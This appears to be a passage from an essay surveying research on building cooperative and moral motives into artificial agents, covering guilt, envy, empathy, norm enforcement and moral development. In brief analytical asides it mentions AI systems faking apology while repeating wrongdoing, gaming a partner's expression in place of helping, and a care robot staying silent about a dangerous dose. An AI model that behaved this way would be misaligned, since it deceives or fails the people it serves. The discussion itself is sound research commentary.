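In Cleanup, waste builds up in an orchard's water supply. Apples grow more slowly as the waste increases, and stop growing when it passes a certain level. Agents can remove the waste, but they have to leave the orchard to do so and earn nothing for it. Each agent would therefore prefer to pick apples while others clean.

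In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby. At each step, an empty spot has a 5% chance of growing an apple if it has at least three apples near it, a 0.5% chance if it has one, and no chance if it has none. Agents that pick quickly get more apples at first, but if they pick every apple in an area, none grow back there for the rest of the game.

Agents that learned only from their own scores did badly in both games. Hughes and colleagues wanted to add inequity aversion, but agents pick apples at different moments, so even equally successful agents rarely receive equal rewards at any one step. They therefore gave each agent a running total of its rewards, in which older rewards gradually fade, and let every agent see all the totals.

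The fading totals also help to explain why small weights had large effects. Suppose totals fade by 2.5% per step and an agent picks one more apple than everyone else. If nobody catches up, the agent's penalty is β on the first step, 0.975β on the next, and so on, which eventually adds up to 40β. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with β at 0.05 and α at 5. At that value of β, the penalties for the extra apple add up to 2 points, twice the 1 point the agent earned by picking it.

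Guilt worked well in Cleanup. In groups of five agents that all had it, two consistently removed large amounts of waste and the group collected many apples. Envy did not help there, because fining an agent for staying in the orchard does not make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, while envy worked even when just one agent in five had it. That agent fined the others for picking too much, and they learned to pick less, but the group lost a huge number of points to fines.

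Hughes and colleagues think these penalties work mainly as an early warning. The damage from overpicking appears long after the act, so an agent has trouble connecting the two, whereas the penalty for inequality comes almost at once. When the researchers delayed the penalty, its benefit disappeared.

Three smaller experiments show how guilt and envy affect agents' behavior when there is no shared resource to protect. Two agents were in separate rooms and could affect each other only by pressing a button. Agents with guilt gave apples away, even when this could only reduce their own score. Agents with envy pressed a button that destroyed a richer agent's apples, although they gained nothing by it.

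Envy is therefore a poor substitute for a sense of wrongdoing. Suppose one agent picks 10 apples from its own orchard while a slower neighbour picks 4 from another. With Hughes and colleagues' weights, the neighbour's score is 4 − 5 × 6, or −26. If the neighbour gives up 1 point to fine the faster agent 50, its score rises to about 0.85. The faster agent has harmed no one, but the formula would give the same scores if that agent had stolen its apples.

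Guilt has a different weakness, which Hughes and colleagues acknowledge. Agents with guilt are easy to exploit, because a selfish agent can stay in the orchard while the others clean, and the group cooperates only if nearly every agent has guilt.

The method also requires agents to know one another's scores, which people and robots seldom do. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (October 2026) looks for ways to get cooperation from agents that cannot observe others' rewards. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) aims to correct social incentives in games where players are in unequal positions, like the two apple pickers.

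### Mixing different degrees of concern

People vary in how much they care about others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents similar differences using a measure from psychology called Social Value Orientation. It expresses the split of rewards between an agent and the others as an angle:

θ = arctan(others' average reward ÷ own reward).

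The angle is 0° if all the reward goes to the agent, 45° if it is split equally, and 90° if it all goes to the others. Each agent has a target angle and loses reward in proportion to the gap between the target and the actual angle. The angle depends only on proportions, so an agent with a target of 45° gets the same intrinsic reward whether everyone has 1 apple or 100.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at a time to play Cleanup or HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples. Agents in some populations all had the same target, while in others the targets varied around an average. The table gives the average total score and a measure of equality, which is 1 when all agents earn the same and 0 when one agent gets everything.

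| Population | HarvestPatch score | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup score | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All 0°** | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| **All 45°** | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| **All 90°** | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| **Mixed, average 45°** | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| **Mixed, average 75°** | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Populations of pure altruists scored well in total but shared the apples very unequally. Every agent preferred the reward to go to others, but some agents had to receive it, so most worked for the group while a few specialised in eating the apples. Because the total score doesn't reflect this inequality, McKee and colleagues also compared the median agent's score. In HarvestPatch it averaged 27.8 in the mixed populations and 15.8 in the uniform ones. In Cleanup it averaged 14.4 and 4.2.

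The experiment does not show that variety caused the improvement. McKee and colleagues trained uniform populations only at 0°, 45° and 90°, so the successful mixed populations at 75° cannot be compared with uniform ones at the same angle. At 45°, the effect of mixing in HarvestPatch was small compared with the variation between runs, and both kinds of population scored almost nothing in Cleanup. Some of the benefit at 75° may come from agents giving a little weight to their own reward. There is some separate evidence for variety in HarvestPatch, where a wider spread of targets went with slightly higher median scores when the average target was high. McKee and colleagues found no significant effect of this kind in Cleanup.

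The targets did affect individual behaviour. In a mixed population, agents with higher targets more often left the last apple in a patch, kept further from others while harvesting, and cleaned more waste. They also tended to go and clean while apples were still in view. McKee and colleagues had not specified any of these habits in the reward.

Training with varied partners may also prepare an agent for partners it has not met. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) notes that agents that cannot adapt to new partners may miss chances to cooperate, and calls training against partners with diverse policies a promising remedy.

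### Letting evolution shape the motive

Hughes and McKee both chose in advance a formula for how agents respond to one another's rewards. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) instead evolved these responses.

Each agent had a large neural network that chose its actions and a very small one, the reward network, that computed an intrinsic reward from the five players' recent rewards. The action network learned quickly, by reinforcement learning during play. The reward network stayed fixed during this learning and changed only through selection. Selection could therefore favor reward networks for their long-term results, while the agent received the intrinsic reward immediately.

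Wang and colleagues tried several arrangements in Cleanup and Harvest.

| Reward networks | Choice of players | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | Random | About 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest |
| **One per agent, selected on that agent's score** | Random | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| **None** | Cooperators play with cooperators | No better than random choice |
| **One per agent, selected on that agent's score** | Cooperators play with cooperators | Very good in both games |
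| **One shared by all five players, selected on their total score** | Random | Very good in both games |

In the second arrangement, a reward network that makes an agent clean the river leaves it less time to pick apples, so selection tends to remove that network. Grouping cooperators together solves this problem, but it requires a reliable signal of who is cooperative. The program supplied this signal by counting, for example, how often each agent had cleaned.

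Sharing the network solves the problem without such a signal. All five players in a game have the same motive, so a generous motive cannot lose to a selfish one within the group. It competes only with the motives of other groups, as in group selection. The action networks still competed on individual scores. The agents did as well as those with the inequity aversion that Hughes and colleagues designed by hand.

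Selection also produced different motives for the two games. In Cleanup, agents only needed to find other agents' rewards rewarding. The network that evolved in Harvest was more complex, with two large weights of opposite sign. Wang and colleagues suspect the network needed both to stop agents from taking too many apples. They see the difference between the games as an argument against designing motives by hand, since a designer may not know which motive a situation requires. The difference is also a reason to doubt that a motive that evolved in one game will work in another.

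### Rewards based on moral theories

Ethical theories are another source of motives. In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi gave Q-learning agents five rewards based on such theories. An agent given one of these rewards learned from it alone, so its own winnings mattered only if the theory counted them. Pairs of agents played 10,000 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt or the volunteer's dilemma, in which both players do worst if neither volunteers.

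Their prisoner's dilemma used payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The reward definitions alone determine how each agent should treat a partner that always defects.

| Agent | Intrinsic reward | For cooperating with a defector | For defecting against a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Utilitarian** | Both players' payoffs added together | 5 | 4 |
| **Deontological (rule-based)** | −5 for defecting after the partner cooperated, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 |
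| **Virtue: equality** | 1 − (difference in payoffs ÷ total) | 0.4 | 1 |
| **Virtue: kindness** | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 | 5 | 0 |
| **Virtue: mixed** | Average of equality and kindness, with kindness scaled to 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The utilitarian, kind and mixed agents do better by their own standards if they keep cooperating, so a selfish partner can earn 4 in every round while they earn 1. The rule-based agent has no reason to prefer either move, so its behaviour depends on habits from earlier in training. Only the equality agent has a clear reason to defend itself. But it gets a reward of 1 for both mutual defection and mutual cooperation, so two equality agents could defect forever with no reason to change.

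The mixed agent's weakness depends on how much weight it gives equality. In their main results, Tennant and colleagues weight equality and kindness equally. If equality had a weight above 0.625, the agent would behave much like tit-for-tat, defecting against a defector but still cooperating with a cooperator. It would also get more from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection.

In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi moved on from pairs to mixed populations, where individual interactions can have complex effects on the whole group. A simple calculation with the same payoffs shows why the mixture matters. If eight kind agents and two selfish ones all play one another, the selfish agents defect and average 3.8 per round, while the kind agents average 2.6, so the selfish agents learn that defecting works. If the eight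 are instead equality agents, which cooperate among themselves and copy each partner's last move, a selfish agent that always defects averages only about 2. It would earn 3 per round from each equality agent by cooperating, so it has a reason to change, although the equality agents are no more generous than the kind ones. The same researchers have since used moral rewards to train a language model.

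### Empathy as a shared bodily state

All of these rewards depend on scores or moves. A motive based on empathy could instead depend on another individual's physical state. In a 2023 article in *Science Robotics*, Leonardo Christov-Moore, Kingson Man and others proposed artificial empathy as a way to prevent antisocial robots. Researchers distinguish cognitive empathy, knowing what state another individual is in, from affective empathy, being affected by that state.

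In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, Yoshida and Man (2024) compared the two in simulated agents whose basic motive was to keep their own energy at a healthy level. Each agent has a drive that rises as its energy moves away from that level. The agent's reward at each step is the amount by which its drive falls, so eating is rewarding only when the agent needs food.

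The first experiment was based on studies of capuchin monkeys that shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, could eat or pass food to another, the Partner, which could do nothing except get hungry. Each agent's energy was either high or low, with a 10% chance of dropping from high to low at each step. A trial ended if either agent stayed low for ten steps. In the affective condition, the Possessor's total drive was

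D = own drive + 0.5 × Partner's drive.

The drive is about 0.05 when energy is high and 3.0 when it is low. Suppose the Possessor has just eaten and the Partner is hungry. Passing food carries a 10% risk that the Possessor's own energy will drop, an average loss of about 0.3, while eating again carries no such risk. Without the coupling, the Possessor can therefore only lose by passing food. With the coupling, feeding the Partner also lowers the total drive by about 1.5, so passing food is clearly better. If both are hungry, the Possessor gains twice as much by feeding itself first.

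The results fit this calculation. Without the coupling, a Possessor that could see the Partner's state did no better than one that could not. With the coupling, both agents survived much longer. A Possessor with the coupling passed far more food than necessary if it could not see the Partner's state. If it could, it learned to pass food mainly when the Partner was hungry. Yoshida and Man got similar results in two larger environments. In one, an agent fetched food for a partner too weak to move.

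The Partner in the first experiment could never repay or punish the Possessor, so reciprocity cannot explain why the Possessor helped. The form of the reward also prevents an agent from profiting by letting its partner starve and then rescuing it, because the agent loses at least as much reward during the decline as it gains from the rescue.

These agents received their partners' exact hunger levels as input. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) had the Possessor infer hunger from the Partner's outward expression, a set of five numbers. Both agents turned hunger into expressions in the same way, so the Possessor could learn what expressions meant by comparing its own expressions with its own hunger, and then use this to estimate the Partner's hunger.

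In an environment where the Possessor had to carry food across a small grid, pairs with only the coupling lasted about 2,100 steps on average. They lasted 2,600 to 2,800 steps when the Possessor also received information about the Partner's state. Pairs with that information but no coupling lasted about 350. Pairs with the coupling still lasted between 1,100 and 1,600 steps when the Possessor's reading of expressions was untrained and essentially arbitrary, which surprised the researchers.

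This is a step toward detecting need, which the earlier agents did not have to do. But it works only if both agents express hunger in the same way. A battery-powered robot has no experience from which to infer what a human frown means, and a patient who hides pain would mislead even an agent with a human body. An agent with more options than the Possessor might also learn to change its partner's expression without providing food.

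### How much has emerged?

One objection to all this work is that the designers built the values in themselves. Hughes and colleagues wanted agents to avoid inequality, so they penalised it. Yoshida and Man's agents reliably shared food only once the researchers had made the Partner's hunger count as the Possessor's own. Hughes and colleagues make a similar objection to rewarding agents for the group's total score, which they argue assumes away the question of how altruism emerges in individuals.

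The usual reply is that designers provide only a simple motive and the agents have to discover how to act on it. The agents in Cleanup learned without instruction to divide the work so that two cleaned and three picked apples, and McKee and colleagues' agents learned to spread out across the patches in the same way. Humans also start life with motives they did not choose, so a built-in motive does not by itself make the resulting behaviour less genuine.

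This reply works better for some experiments than for others. An agent gets the kindness reward for making the move called "cooperate", so it has almost nothing left to discover. Inequity aversion specifies an outcome, and agents have to find the behaviour that produces it. Wang and colleagues specified even less, because the motive also emerged through selection. *Learning Roles with Emergent Social Value Orientations* (2023) likewise treats the orientations as something that should emerge during learning. But Wang and colleagues still chose to select shared networks on the group's total score, and that choice determined whether the method succeeded.

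The seeds also needed a lot of tuning. Hughes and colleagues searched through many values of α and β, and McKee and colleagues set the strength of their intrinsic reward separately for each game, choosing the value that gave the highest total score. A child has to rely on much the same motives at home, at school and among strangers. If designers have to adjust a seed for each new game until the agents cooperate, the cooperation is better evidence of the designers' skill than of the agents' moral development.

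Tennant and colleagues see the designer's involvement as an advantage because people can inspect and control a written principle. They leave open whose values it should express. This position is reasonable for anyone who mainly wants safe machines, but accepting it means giving up much of the original hope that ethical dispositions would arise without anyone specifying them.

The designer also decides whose welfare counts. Every social reward described here covers a fixed set of agents. If the river in Cleanup contained fish that died whenever an agent removed waste, the agents with guilt would kill them as readily as the selfish ones would, because the fish have no score to include in the reward.

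## Guilt, apology, punishment and shared norms

An intrinsic reward for helping others lasts only as long as a designer maintains it. In *Evolutionary Machine Ethics*, Han and Pereira look for moral capacities that could survive on their own. They start with simple strategies for a game like the prisoner's dilemma and add one capacity, such as guilt, apology or the ability to recognise intentions. Using the capacity usually lowers the agent's payoff. They then test whether selection favours the capacity and whether cooperation spreads with it.

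Han and Pereira, as functionalists, define a mental state by what it does rather than what it is made of. Guilt in their models, like the simple anger described earlier, is a way of responding that need not involve feeling.

### How guilt can survive selection

In *Social Manifestation of Guilt Leads to Stable Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues (2017) gave each agent a counter and a threshold. Each time an agent defects, its counter rises by 1. Once the counter reaches the threshold, a guilt penalty reduces the agent's payoff. The penalty represents an apology or self-punishment and benefits no other agent. Some agents also switch to cooperating for the rest of the match.

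In the basic version, an agent either never feels guilty or feels guilty after its first defection. Some agents always cooperate. The others all begin by defecting, and they differ in what they do next:

- A remorseless defector feels no guilt and keeps defecting.
- An unreformed defector pays the guilt cost after each defection but keeps defecting.
- A reformed defector pays the guilt cost once and then cooperates.

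Suppose that a match lasts ten rounds and that cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the partner 2. The table shows total payoffs when the guilt cost is 2. With private guilt, an agent feels guilty about any defection. With social guilt, it feels guilty only if its partner cooperated, or defected and also showed guilt.

| | Private guilt | Social guilt |
|---|---|---|
| **Reformed defector against its own kind** | 7 | 7 |
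| **Reformed defector against a remorseless one** | −11 | 0 |
| **Remorseless defector against a reformed one** | 18 | 0 |
| **Remorseless defector against its own kind** | 0 | 0 |

Private guilt cannot survive here because a defector without remorse gets a higher payoff against either type of partner. Social guilt protects the reformed defector because it cooperates only with partners who show remorse and keeps defecting against the rest.

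The guilt cost also has to be high enough. If it is only 0.5, an unreformed defector earns 13 against a reformed one, which loses 9.5. The unreformed defector is in effect faking guilt, and at this price faking is worthwhile. If the guilt cost is too high, on the other hand, two reformed defectors never recover what they paid in the first round. Pereira and colleagues show that reformed defectors have the advantage over both other kinds of defector when

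*c* < γ < (Ω − 1)(*b* − *c*),

where γ is the guilt cost, Ω is the number of rounds, and *b* and *c* are the benefit and cost of cooperating. In this example, γ must be between 1 and 9.

That condition compares two strategies at a time. When all the strategies competed in simulations, reformed defectors were the most common type only when the guilt cost was between about 1 and 1.5. Doubling the benefit of cooperation widened the range to between 1 and 5. Unconditional cooperators probably explain much of the difference. With a guilt cost of 2, an unconditional cooperator earns 8 against a reformed defector, while two reformed defectors earn 7 each against one another, so unconditional cooperators can replace reformed defectors. Remorseless defectors can then exploit the cooperators, as happened with tit-for-tat.

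Private guilt does better when agents interact only with their neighbours. In *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt*, Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2023) deducted more from agents' payoffs for social guilt than for private guilt, since finding out what others feel takes effort. On networks, both kinds of guilt could evolve because guilt-prone agents formed clusters that protected them from exploiters. Guilt-prone agents also survived over a wider range of deductions than in populations where everyone met everyone else.

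A designer who does not rely on selection can build private guilt into an agent directly. Ronald Arkin and a colleague proposed this in 2009 for military robots. The robot's guilt value rises after a wrongful lethal action, and once that value passes a threshold, the robot can no longer take lethal action.

The guilt that survives in well-mixed populations is narrower than a human conscience, because agents feel it only toward those who cooperate or show remorse. Pereira and colleagues defend this restriction with the example of war, where it makes little sense to feel guilty about harming someone who is trying to harm you. But a person who has done neither, such as an unconscious patient, can still deserve better treatment.

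The mechanism also depends on telling real guilt from fake guilt. *When It's Good to Feel Bad* (Rosenstock and O'Connor, 2018) models guilt and apology separately and finds that guilt is more likely to evolve when it is hard to fake. This is a problem for language models, which can easily write a moving apology and then repeat the behaviour they apologised for.

### Commitment, apology and forgiveness

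People often try to prevent wrongdoing by making an agreement first. In Han and Pereira's commitment models, one player pays to arrange an agreement before the game, and a partner who accepts and then defects has to pay compensation. Fake committers can exploit this by accepting the agreement and defecting anyway, and free riders can exploit it by cooperating under agreements without ever paying to arrange one.

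High compensation deters fake committers, but raising it beyond roughly the cost of arranging the agreement plus the benefit of cooperation achieves nothing more. If arranging an agreement costs 1 and cooperation brings a benefit of 4, compensation of about 5 is enough. The cost of arranging the agreement also has to be small compared with the benefit of cooperation, so a contract makes sense for buying a house but not for sharing a cake. Cooperation spreads more easily if both players share this cost. In group projects, a central institution can solve the free-rider problem by arranging the agreements itself.

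Agreements can also break down by accident. In the apology models, a player who defects by mistake can compensate its partner, who may then forgive it and continue cooperating. The compensation has to be larger than what the player saves by defecting. If a player saves 1 by defecting and gives only 0.5 in compensation to be forgiven, it gains 0.5 each time it defects and apologises. When compensation is below this limit, forgiveness leads to less cooperation than revenge does. Apology also works poorly without a prior agreement, because some players accept apologies but never offer them.

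Without apologies, the most successful players in long agreements cooperate until the partner breaks the agreement, then defect for the rest of the match. Players who forgive do better only when cooperation brings a large benefit compared with its cost.

Han and Pereira call an apology sincere if the offender gives up enough to make it. This test is useful in a simulation where everyone has similar resources, but a rich offender could pass it without any regret. The models show how much an offender must give up to keep insincere players from taking over, but not how an agent could come to regret the harm itself.

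### Evolving a moral sense from rules

In all these models, the researchers wrote the list of strategies. In *Evolutionary Ethics in Agent Societies*, Spronck and Berendsen (2009) instead let agents evolve their own rules of behaviour, and called these rules a moral sense.

Two hundred agents started on a 30 by 30 grid. Each lost 10 units of health per round and died when its health ran out or after 100 rounds. Each agent had five to seven rules that determined its actions based on conditions such as its own health or the age of the nearest agent. It could wander, forage for up to 20 units of food, steal 25 units of health from another agent, or give away a quarter of its own health. Children inherited a mixture of their parents' rules, with occasional mutations.

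The researchers ran each society for 20,000 rounds and counted what adults did in the last 5,000. They also tried giving agents a public reputation or a memory of how others had treated them.

| Version | Stealing | Sharing |
|---|---|---|
| **Basic** | 45.9% | 0.2% |
| **Memory of past treatment** | 36.5% | 0.4% |
| **Reputation based on the balance of sharing and stealing** | 35.0% | 0.2% |
| **One act of sharing gives a good reputation for life** | 37.8% | 3.7% |
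| **One theft gives a bad reputation for life** | 20.0% | 0.2% |

The basic societies were stable even though almost half of their members' actions were thefts. A society can therefore survive for hundreds of generations with a "moral sense" that is not worth copying.

Spronck and Berendsen also made children too weak to survive without help. At first every society died out. When they removed stealing and started with 900 agents, 20 of 2,000 societies survived. Sharing, mostly parents feeding their children, made up 15.5% of the actions in these 20. This is the study's best result for altruism, but societies whose parents did not share could not have lasted long enough to be counted. In another version, they gave parents a built-in instinct to feed their children. Those societies survived with stealing allowed, but sharing made up only 0.8% of the actions that came from evolved rules.

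Spronck and Berendsen conclude that ethical behaviour can evolve in the right circumstances, which they admit were highly specific. The large fall in stealing when thieves had a permanent bad reputation may be more informative. Agents evolved rules for stealing from known thieves, so many thieves died before they could reproduce. Stealing from a thief was in effect a punishment that gave the punisher 25 units of health, whereas punishing someone usually leaves the punisher worse off.

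### Who pays for punishment

In the public goods game described earlier, a free rider among three full contributors ends with 25 coins, but would have had only 20 by contributing too. Suppose each contributor can pay 1 coin to take 3 from the free rider. If all three do so, the free rider ends with 16 and would have done better to contribute.

However, each contributor would prefer to leave the punishing to the other two. The free rider would still end with 19, so the punishment would still work, and the contributor would save a coin. If all three reason this way, nobody punishes. Economists call this the second-order free-rider problem.

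The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter showed in 2002 that people in a public goods experiment would pay to punish free riders whom they would not meet again. *We'll pay to get revenge on an algorithm* (Dolan, 2026) reports experiments in which more than 6,000 participants gave up money to punish unfair algorithms as often as unfair humans. People might therefore be willing to help enforce norms among artificial agents, but losing money will change an algorithm's behaviour only if the algorithm learns from the loss.

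Another solution is to punish those who fail to punish. In 1992, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson modelled a "moralistic" strategy whose followers cooperate and punish anyone who fails to cooperate or to punish. If the penalties are large enough, this strategy is stable once it is common. Maintaining it then takes little punishment, because hardly anyone breaks the rule.

The same strategy can stabilise almost any other behaviour, as Boyd and Richerson say in the title of their paper, *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*. Suppose a group of four has a rule that everyone must throw a coin into the sea each day. Obeying costs 1 coin. Someone who refuses loses 9, because each of the other three takes 3. Someone who obeys but won't punish a refuser saves 1 coin, then loses 6 to the two who do punish. Nobody can gain by breaking the rule, though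 the whole group would be better off without it.

Their result shows which norms can last once most people enforce them. It implies that a norm's survival is poor evidence that the norm is good. These norms need not be equally likely, though, because groups with wasteful norms may lose members or resources to groups with better ones.

### Learning norms from punishment

Boyd and Richerson's agents already know the rule. An artificial agent that enters an existing society would have to learn that society's rules, and one way is to watch what others punish.

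Eugene Vinitsky and colleagues built a reinforcement learning agent that learns a group's norms from its punishments. Each agent can see every punishment in the group, but not the other agents' rewards or policies. A classifier network in each agent learns from these punishments to predict whether the group will approve or disapprove of a given behaviour. The agent is also intrinsically motivated to punish in line with the group. In one game, players plant berries of several colours in a shared field. The berries ripen faster when a single colour dominates, so the players need to agree on what to plant even if they prefer different colours.

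Norms emerged in groups of these agents and, under some conditions, improved the group's results. These agents are an advance on the inequity-averse agents described earlier, which had to know everyone's rewards. Robots from different companies might well be able to observe one another's sanctions without sharing their rewards.

However, the classifier learns only what the group punishes, not why. If most of the early punishments happen to fall on agents that plant red berries, others will learn to disapprove of planting red and will punish it too, which gives everyone more examples to learn from. This process can help a group settle on one colour, but it could reinforce a harmful norm in the same way.

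Raphael Köster and colleagues found in 2022 that even a pointless norm can be useful to learning agents. Their agents foraged for berries, including a poisonous kind. The poison acted after a delay, so agents had trouble working out which berry had harmed them. In some groups the poisonous berry was taboo. An agent that ate it became visibly marked, and others earned a reward for punishing marked agents. Punishment came much sooner than the poison's effects, and these groups learned to avoid the berry better than groups without a taboo.

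The researchers then added a second taboo, on a harmless berry. Agents lost some good food by avoiding it, yet groups with both taboos did better overall than those with only the useful one. Köster and colleagues argue that the second taboo helped by giving agents more practice at punishing. Agents had no reason to obey a rule until others had learned to enforce it. With more offences to punish, they learned enforcement sooner, which also made the useful taboo more effective.

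The experiment shows how a group can learn to enforce a norm, but it reveals little about where good norms come from. The researchers decided which berries were taboo, marked the offenders, and rewarded agents for punishing them, which avoided the second-order free-rider problem. If the researchers had made the most nutritious berry taboo, the agents would have had the same reason to punish each other for eating it.

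### The theory of appropriateness

Joel Leibo worked on both experiments, and in 2024 he and his colleagues turned this approach into a general account of social behaviour in *A Theory of Appropriateness with Applications to Generative Artificial Intelligence*. They propose that people usually decide what to do by implicitly asking what a person like them does in a situation like this one, rather than by calculating which action will bring the greatest reward. The brain does this by completing a pattern from past experience, somewhat as a language model continues a text.

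Norms influence behavior through sanctions, which include approval as well as punishment. Some norms are explicit, such as a law or a sign on a door. Others are implicit, and people may follow them for years without being able to state them. A new employee may learn not to joke in a certain meeting because nobody laughed the first time.

What is appropriate therefore varies with the place, the role and the period, and may be arbitrary. A joke that suits a comedian on stage could get a doctor dismissed. Leibo and colleagues conclude that an AI system should not behave identically everywhere, and that the communities that use it should have a say in what counts as appropriate. In a 2025 paper they added that designers should not assume people would eventually agree on one set of values if they reasoned well enough. The researchers would rather find ways for people to live together while continuing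 to disagree.

The theory plausibly explains how a language model can pick up manners that nobody programmed, but it is hard to test because almost any behaviour can be explained afterwards as the completion of some pattern. Researchers could test it more strongly by predicting how an agent's behaviour should change when its role or the group's sanctions change but its payoffs do not.

Appropriateness also differs from ethics as defined here, because explaining why people follow a norm does not give anyone a reason to follow it. In a society with slavery, for example, returning a runaway slave may have been appropriate for a person of a certain position, and the neighbours may have punished anyone who refused.

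### Can good enforcement be designed?

An agent that learns norms from sanctions will learn whichever norms its group enforces. In a gang it would learn never to talk to the police, and in a company that punishes whistleblowers it would learn to keep quiet about fraud. In *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals*, Pereira, Han and Lopes (2021) similarly warn against teaching machines the most common moral opinions, because agreement is not a reliable guide to what is right. But their own approach judges strategies by whether they survive, and Boyd and Richerson's result shows that survival is not a reliable guide either.

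The usual reply is that people can design the enforcement. Many punishment schemes fail because defectors can punish cooperators, as criminal gangs do to people who report them. Han and Pereira describe a model in which some players could propose agreements before a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and only those who broke an agreement had to pay compensation. This held back the defectors who punished cooperators long enough for players who punished defection to spread. The players who punished defection eventually replaced those who proposed agreements, because they did not have to pay to arrange agreements.

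Limiting sanctions to broken promises can also prevent excessive punishment. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) summarises a model in which developers race to dominate a market with AI and decide at each step whether to take safety precautions. Punishing every developer that skipped precautions reduced dangerous behaviour, but it also suppressed innovation in cases where the risk was worth taking. Punishing only developers that had broken a voluntary safety commitment still reduced dangerous behaviour, without suppressing beneficial innovation.

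These are good reasons to think that the choice of enforcement matters, and that a society need not end up with Boyd and Richerson's "anything else". But somebody still has to decide which behaviour to punish. This brings back part of the problem that learning was supposed to solve, though perhaps in an easier form, because a court can judge one case at a time and correct its mistakes without writing a complete moral code in advance. It also matters who can impose sanctions. If two petrol stations fix prices, drivers cannot punish them by refusing to cooperate, but a competition authority can fine both.

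Even well-designed enforcement leaves gaps. Suppose hospital staff scold a care robot whenever it interrupts a doctor, which is usually a sensible rule. The robot learns to stay silent, even when a doctor prepares ten times the correct dose. The hospital can add an exception for wrong doses, but it cannot list every emergency. To speak up in a case that nobody has punished or praised, the robot would have to recognise the danger to the patient and treat it as a reason to break the rule. Young children do much the same when they resist some harmful rules even though an authority supports them.

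## Moral development and the idea of raising a machine

Children learn to treat danger to other people as a reason to break a rule, although nobody gives them a list of emergencies. Psychologists disagree about how they do it. People who want to raise machines as we raise children have borrowed from most of the competing theories, including some ideas that psychologists have since abandoned.

### Piaget, Kohlberg and Turiel

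Piaget played marbles with Swiss children and asked them where the rules came from. In *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932), he described two stages. Young children treat rules as fixed by authority and judge acts by their results. When Piaget told them about a boy who broke fifteen cups by accident and another who broke one while stealing jam, many thought the first boy was naughtier. From about the age of ten, children see rules as agreements that the players can change, and they judge acts by intentions. Piaget thought this change came mainly from dealing with other children as equals.

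Psychologists still accept that intentions matter more to children as they grow older, but they have abandoned the ages Piaget gave for this change. In 1980, for example, Sharon Nelson found that even three-year-olds could take motives into account if pictures made them clear.

Kohlberg extended Piaget's work into adulthood. In his best-known story, Heinz cannot afford the drug that would save his dying wife and must decide whether to steal it. Kohlberg was interested in people's reasons, not in whether they said yes or no. The descriptions of his six stages below follow *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test* (Tanmay, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), and the reasons given with them are illustrations.

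| Stage | Main concern | A possible reason about Heinz |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Avoiding punishment | He would go to prison. |
| **2** | Own interests and fair exchange | She would do the same for him. |
| **3** | Approval from others | A good husband would steal it. |
| **4** | Law and social order | Nobody could run a shop if theft were allowed. |
| **5** | Individual rights and fair procedures | Her right to live outweighs a property law. |
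| **6** | Universal principles | Anyone's life would justify it, even a stranger's. |

Kohlberg's group interviewed 58 American boys repeatedly over twenty years and found that they moved through the stages in order, with few reversals. John Snarey's 1985 review of 45 studies in 27 countries found the first four stages almost everywhere, but Stage 5 was rare in traditional village societies. So few people reasoned at Stage 6 that Kohlberg's group stopped scoring it.

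Many psychologists therefore accept the early part of the sequence as a description of how people justify their decisions, but fewer accept it as a theory of morality as a whole. Critics say that it favours individualistic cultures, is biased against women, and neglects emotion and intuition. Augusto Blasi's 1980 review of the research also found that moral reasoning predicts behaviour only modestly, so someone who gives a Stage 5 argument for returning a lost wallet may still keep it.

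Elliot Turiel challenged the idea that young children simply defer to authority. He and his colleagues asked children whether an act would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it or the school had no rule against it. Children as young as three or four usually said that hitting would still be wrong, but wearing pyjamas to school would be fine. Turiel called rules like the one against hitting moral and rules like the one about pyjamas conventional. He thought children learned the difference largely by seeing what happens to victims, since a child who is hit cries whether or not there is a rule against hitting.

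Other researchers have replicated this finding many times, and it is probably the most secure of the three theories' main claims. They still dispute where people draw the line. Jonathan Haidt and colleagues found in 1993 that many people in Brazil and the United States considered harmless but disgusting or disrespectful acts, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag, to be wrong everywhere.

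An agent that learns norms only from punishment lacks a basis for Turiel's distinction between moral rules and conventions. If people scold a robot equally for interrupting a doctor and for dropping a patient, it has no reason to treat the two rules differently. To tell them apart, the robot would also have to observe what happens to the patient.

### The child as a statistical learner

More recent theories try to explain how children extract rules from experience. In 1996 Jenny Saffran and colleagues played eight-month-olds two minutes of continuous artificial speech. The babies could then tell its "words" from other sequences of syllables, although the only clue was how often one syllable followed another. Most psychologists now accept that infants learn from such regularities. The philosopher Shaun Nichols and colleagues have extended the idea to moral rules.

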